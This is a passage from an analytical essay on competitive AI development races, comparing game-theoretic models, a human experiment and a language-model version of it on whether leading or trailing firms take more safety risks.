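Gan's model leaves out the feedback from revenue to compute, which is its most important omission for a compounding lead. Income from customers neither buys chips nor counts towards a lab's payoff. At a research share of 95%, or at 75% when safety takes 25%, customers get no compute. A real lab that did this would lose the income that pays for its chips. Including revenue could slow the race, because labs would keep more compute for customers, or speed it up, because a better AI system would bring in more money for the next one. Gan's figures are useful for comparing the strength of different incentives, but not for forecasting how long a takeoff would last or how likely it is to end in disaster.

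### More firms and more resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm chooses how to divide its resources between speed and safety, whereas Gan holds safety spending fixed. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but putting more into safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a disaster, though the AGI takes longer to develop.

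When more firms share a fixed pool of resources and put more of it into speed, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Gan also finds that more labs make the race more dangerous, although in that model each lab keeps its own compute when another joins. The figures for a single lab follow from the hurdle formula.

| Number of labs | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
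|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each new lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces each lab's share of the total danger. In this table, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the hurdle peaks at three labs and falls slightly with a fourth. Each lab may then do less research, but the total risk still rises with the number of labs in Gan's calculations for one to five labs. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that two rivals develop at least as far as a monopolist would before they stop.

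Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that number, the expected value is positive. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

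For example, suppose that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it, that a disaster costs each firm 100, and that a safe victory is worth 60. The expected value is then 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4 for the winner and −40 for each loser. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than lose.

When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. The critical number also determines whether AGI is then more or less likely to cause a disaster when it arrives. With fewer firms than this number, a disaster becomes less likely because the firms can increase safety as well as speed, but with more firms it becomes more likely.

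The value of delay may explain this reversal. When AGI is worth having, firms lose by waiting for it. Firms with more resources will get there soon anyway, so they gain less from speeding up further and can spend more on safety. When AGI has a negative expected value, firms benefit from delaying it. But if a firm's rivals have enough resources to build AGI soon, holding back delays it only a little, so the firm has less reason to do so.

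### What this means for a leader and for consolidation

A leader with more compute than its rivals could use the extra for speed or safety. In Gan's model, a lab with twice as much compute as each of its two rivals could match their pace with a research share of 25% instead of 50%. That would free a quarter of its compute, which is ten times as much as a rival spends on safety. If it kept its research share at 50%, it would finish in a little over 14 months instead of 18, and its chance of winning would rise from 33% to about 40%. The leader can therefore spend more on safety without falling behind its rivals, but it would give up some of that higher chance of winning.

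Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result suggests that a leader with few rivals is more likely to spend its extra compute on safety. This is an inference, because the result concerns every firm's resources, not one firm's advantage. A government that subsidised compute for a whole crowded industry would be more likely to make the race faster and more dangerous.

Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, and so can a cautious public project. UChicago Harris adds that if a firm convincingly committed to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down in response. Judging by Gan's figures, that response may be modest. If one of three labs adopts the research share set by the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from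 50% to 35%, and the probability of disaster falls to 57% instead of 6%.

The figures for fewer labs also make mergers look safer than they would be. When Gan reduces the number of labs from three to two, the third lab's compute disappears from the race. In a merger, the new company would own both labs' chips and could use them to go faster. A single lab would be as cautious as labs under the common rule only if no newcomer or foreign developer threatened it. With two labs, the probability of disaster is still 53%, so a common rule for three labs would be far safer than consolidation into two. Competitors would have to agree on how much research to do, which could conflict with competition law. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

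The prospect of consolidation could also speed up the race. If developers expect the government to let the leader take over the market, the prize becomes larger and the losers keep less. A merger that gave every lab's owners a substantial stake would have the opposite effect. If each of Gan's three labs could count on keeping twice as much whether or not it won, the hurdle would fall from 8.3% to about 5.8%, and the labs would spend between 11% and 25% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%.

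## Whether firms treat safety differently when ahead and when behind

The labs in Gan's model choose their pace once, whereas real developers can become more careful after pulling ahead or more reckless after falling behind. If a compounding lead makes the leader more careful and the follower more reckless, its effect on safety depends on which change is larger. The follower's response is harder to predict, because a developer that is losing can either give up or take bigger risks.

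### When a follower gives up and when it gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that compete to be the first to use a dangerous new technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and moves up at random times. A state at the top level can use the technology safely. A state below that level can wait or try to use the technology immediately. An attempt may win the race, cause a disaster that hurts both states, or achieve nothing. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but a state is more likely to cause a disaster with the most powerful version it can build than with a weaker one it understands better.

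Suppose the leader is at the second level and the follower at the first. Both can build a basic version of the technology, but only the leader understands it well. An attempt with this version ends the race 40% of the time. The leader has a 38% chance of winning and a 2% chance of disaster, while the follower has a 20% chance of each. Enmity has the same meaning as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so losing at an enmity of 0.6 is 60% as bad as a disaster.

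The follower gambles if it would rather the race end with its own attempt than with the leader's. At an enmity of 0.6, the follower loses on average 0.6 × 38% + 2%, or about 25% of a disaster, when the leader makes an attempt, but only 20% when it makes its own, so it gambles. At 0.3, it loses only about 13% from the leader's attempt, so it waits. The table follows from the model's rules if one ignores the growth of knowledge during the race. In the second row, the basic version is less effective, and the follower's attempt would win only 5% of the time.

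| Enmity | Chance that an attempt ends the race | What the follower does | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | Waits | 5% |
| 0.6 | 25% | Waits | 8% |
| 0.6 | 40% | Gambles | 28% |

If the follower in the last row caught up, the risk would fall from 28% to 5%, because it could then use the same basic version as safely as the leader. But if a follower that would otherwise wait caught up, it would start making its own attempts, and a disaster would become more likely before either state had mastered the technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore suggests that whether close or unequal races are more dangerous depends on the follower, and that the most dangerous follower is one that hates to lose and still has a reasonable chance of winning.

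A desperate follower can also make the leader less careful. The leader may itself use a more dangerous version to win before the follower causes a disaster. It would then use its lead to finish sooner, whereas Amodei's argument assumes it would use the lead for safety work.

If a lead compounds, the follower's enmity could rise when it realises that it will fall further behind, and it may start to gamble. Later, its technology may be too weak to give it much chance of winning, and it could give up. The race would then be most dangerous while the gap was growing but the follower could still hope to win. This inference goes beyond the model, in which both states learn at the same rate whether they are ahead or behind.

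Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help a frustrated follower catch up or help the leader get so far ahead that the follower quits. Either could make the race safer in some circumstances, but they think reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model, may be better. They find broadly similar results when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. With three states, a race between two leaders and one follower can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader.

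In the same model, progress in safety research can make disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the states avoid the most powerful version they can build if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, both always use it. The model's formulas imply that reducing that version's risk from 21% to 16% would raise the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%. In Gan's model, labs that sped up cancelled out only part of the benefit of better safety research, but here the states' response outweighs the benefit. This is less likely at high enmity, because the states may already be using the most powerful version. A leader that shares its safety research with a moderately hostile follower might therefore do better to share a large improvement than a series of small ones.

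### How much luck and knowledge matter

The states in that model know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, ask what happens if they do not. They also add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the team with the higher score (capability minus safety) always wins. The formula appears in an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022):

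chance of winning = e^(m × own score) / (e^(m × own score) + e^(m × rival's score))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. A competitor whose score is 0.2 higher wins 60% of the time if m is 2, 77% if it is 6, and 98% if it is 20.

When two competitors know they are level, the formula implies that each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. The next table compares this case with a race in which one is ahead by 0.5 and both know it. Enmity is 0.9, and only the winner's technology can cause a disaster.

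| Decisiveness (m) | Safety of each when level | Chance of disaster when level | Leader's safety with a gap | Follower's safety with a gap | Chance of disaster with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 85% | 5% |
| 4 | 56% | 44% | 79% | 46% | 32% |
| 20 | 11% | 89% | 50% | 11% | 54% |

The leader is more careful than the follower in every row. At the two higher levels of decisiveness, it is also more careful than it would be in an evenly matched race, and the gap makes a disaster less likely. But at the lowest level, the gap makes the race slightly more dangerous. Evenly matched competitors take every precaution because cutting safety would hardly improve their odds, while a follower still cuts some safety to make up for its disadvantage.

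Emery and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive if progress comes mainly from using more computing power with known methods, and less decisive if researchers are unsure which methods will work. A lead that compounds through compute therefore probably belongs towards the bottom of the table. In those rows, a gap between firms makes the race much safer than a tie, but even the leader gives up half of the available safety.

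Decisiveness also determines whether competitors should know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can make closely matched teams less careful, but Emery and colleagues found that teams compete less when they discover a wide gap. In one of their examples, the danger outweighs the benefit only if m is above about 6. In a less decisive race, secrecy is more dangerous than openness, because a weak competitor that cannot tell how far behind it is keeps taking risks in the hope of winning. Disaster is least likely if competitors do not even know their own capability, but a developer can hardly avoid learning how good its models are.

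The follower matters more if its technology can cause a disaster even when it loses. Losers are usually less careful, and each competitor can rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its own. If neither competitor knows its own capability or the other's, and enmity is 0.9, giving equal weight to both competitors' safety reduces the safety level they choose by 45%, unless they were already taking every precaution. Frontier developers may be closer to this case than to the one in the table, since several operate highly capable models at the same time.

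### People in a simulated AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reviews laboratory studies of contests and reports that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward. This gives some reason to expect firms that are behind to do the same. The paper's experiment tested this idea in a race between two imaginary technology companies, each run by one participant.

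In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more points. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. The player ahead at the end received a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

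The winner, or both players after a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk set for each pair at 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows a player's average earnings in a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
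|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always choose unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses unsafe once, the rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it adds little risk. But if both players keep answering unsafe choices with more unsafe choices, they lose most of their earnings at the two higher risk levels. At the lowest level, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones.

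After the first round, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Across all rounds, participants also took more risks at the lowest level, by about a third of a standard deviation. The three levels had 98, 105 and 138 participants, respectively. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect, although the researchers had predicted one before the experiment. A short test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices.

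The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe. If a player who is level with the rival and has just played safe would have a 50% chance of choosing unsafe after a safe move by the rival, the estimates imply a chance of about 65% after an unsafe one.

The evidence about position is weaker than the study's title suggests. The study's fullest statistical model lets the effect of being ahead vary with what both players did in the previous round. The table below converts the model's estimates into probabilities. It sets the chance of an unsafe choice at 50% for tied players in every row, so that the rows differ only in the effect of position.

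| Previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Only the rival unsafe | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Only the player unsafe | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Both unsafe | 45% | 50% | 55% |

People who were behind took more risks after a round in which both players had chosen safe. After they had chosen unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest they took fewer. The first effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. In a simpler model with one effect of position across all four situations, players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often, but chance could easily explain the difference.

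It is hard to separate cause from effect here because reckless players tend to get ahead. If they then stay reckless, leaders will look more reckless than their position alone would make them. The researchers did not assign people to positions at random, and they decided to examine position only after their original predictions had failed. A follow-up experiment could give a randomly chosen player a head start.

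The experiment's rules also give leaders a reason for caution that real AI developers may not have. Only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback, so unsafe choices carry no risk for a player who is sure to lose. In a real race, a disaster caused by a follower could ruin the follower and everyone else. The experiment also leaves out harm to the rival and the public, and a lead within it does not help a player move faster. It shows how readily people copy a rival's risk-taking, but provides little evidence about the effect of a compounding lead.

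*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also includes a model in which players gradually switch to strategies that earn more. The model's main version predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. People's choices changed far less. If managers respond as weakly to danger, theories in which a growing risk of disaster restrains developers are too optimistic.

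### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, including both researchers who ran the human experiment, had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rates for seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time.

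Players with similar average rates can behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54% was close to the human average, but the researchers could predict its choices only slightly better than chance from its position, the risk and the previous moves. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest, whatever its position. The rival's last move was the best predictor of choices for Claude Sonnet 5, as it was for people, while position was the best predictor for GPT-5-nano.

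The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. In some of these races, they told each model that its company's executive had a particular attitude to risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices at each position. Players tied for first count as leaders.

| Model and instructions | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no stated attitude | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
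| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no stated attitude | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

With no stated attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the theory of the gambling follower predicts. When it played a risk-seeking executive, it took more risks when ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect that, as in the human experiment, this is because players who often choose the unsafe option are more likely to get ahead. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

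The instructions affected choices much more than position in the race did. In two-player races, changing the executive described in the instructions from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human participants' own attitudes to risk had almost no effect. A company's instructions to an AI system that helps plan its releases might therefore influence the system's advice more than the state of the race does, although a game with a single sentence about an executive is very different from that situation.

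The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected earnings 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but a plausible series of moves doesn't prove they were weighing speed against risk. The results describe how particular models respond to particular prompts and are not evidence of how companies behave.

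### What companies' conduct can show

At least one historical leader did not use its lead to improve safety. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would do so first. Some physicists on the project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they remained uneasy until the first test even though calculations showed this was improbable. The project did not slow down when it lost its rival, and Emery and colleagues cite Ellsberg's observation that it kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat had become apparent. A wartime project whose weapon had other military uses is only a rough guide to what an AI company would do.

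Stafford and colleagues offer Facebook as an example of a company losing ground. Citing press coverage of a whistleblower's claims, they write that it tried to protect a declining market share by knowingly using algorithms that promoted content likely to make people angry. This would fit the theory that followers gamble, but one allegation about one company cannot show that falling behind caused this behavior.

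Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's caution to what rival AI developers do. It does not promise to pause alone, on the grounds that less careful developers would then set the pace. This reason weakens as a lead grows, because a company far enough ahead could pause for a time without rivals overtaking it. The policy is therefore consistent with the view that a secure leader can do more for safety, but also with a company never considering its lead secure enough to pause.

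Amodei's call for a slower pace is a weaker test than it appears of the theory that leaders are more careful. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made the call, which fits the theory. But a leader keeps its lead if every developer slows down equally, and gives up part of it for safety only if it delays while its rivals continue. Amodei also thought that extra time for safety research had become more valuable, which is a reason to slow down whether or not Anthropic was ahead.

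The White House accord is even weaker evidence on whether leaders are more careful than followers, because companies with stronger and weaker models signed the same document.

A better test would use decisions that a company makes alone and to its own disadvantage, such as postponing a finished model. Even then, a company that delays while ahead might be responding to an accident, public criticism or a new legal duty rather than to its lead. To separate these causes, researchers could compare how companies in different positions respond to similar accidents, or how the same company responds before and after it loses the lead. If companies delay for about as long regardless of their position, the accident is the better explanation.

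The lead in Epoch AI's index changes often, so researchers could make many such comparisons. For each release, they could record how long the company tested the finished model and whether it was ahead when testing began. They would have to use its position at the start of testing, because a company may take the lead by cutting its tests short. Otherwise they would repeat the problem in the experiments, where reckless players got ahead and made leaders look reckless.

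Figures on safety spending would help only if companies counted the same things. One company might count work that makes a model follow instructions reliably as safety research, while another might count it as product development. The share of staff working on safety can also differ greatly from the share of compute used for it, since some safety research needs many people but few chips. Even when the definitions match, a company can devote a smaller share of its budget to safety than a rival does and still spend more on it. A leader that spends 5% of a budget of 90 on safety spends 4.5, whereas a follower that gives safety a higher priority and spends 6% of a budget of 70 spends 4.2.
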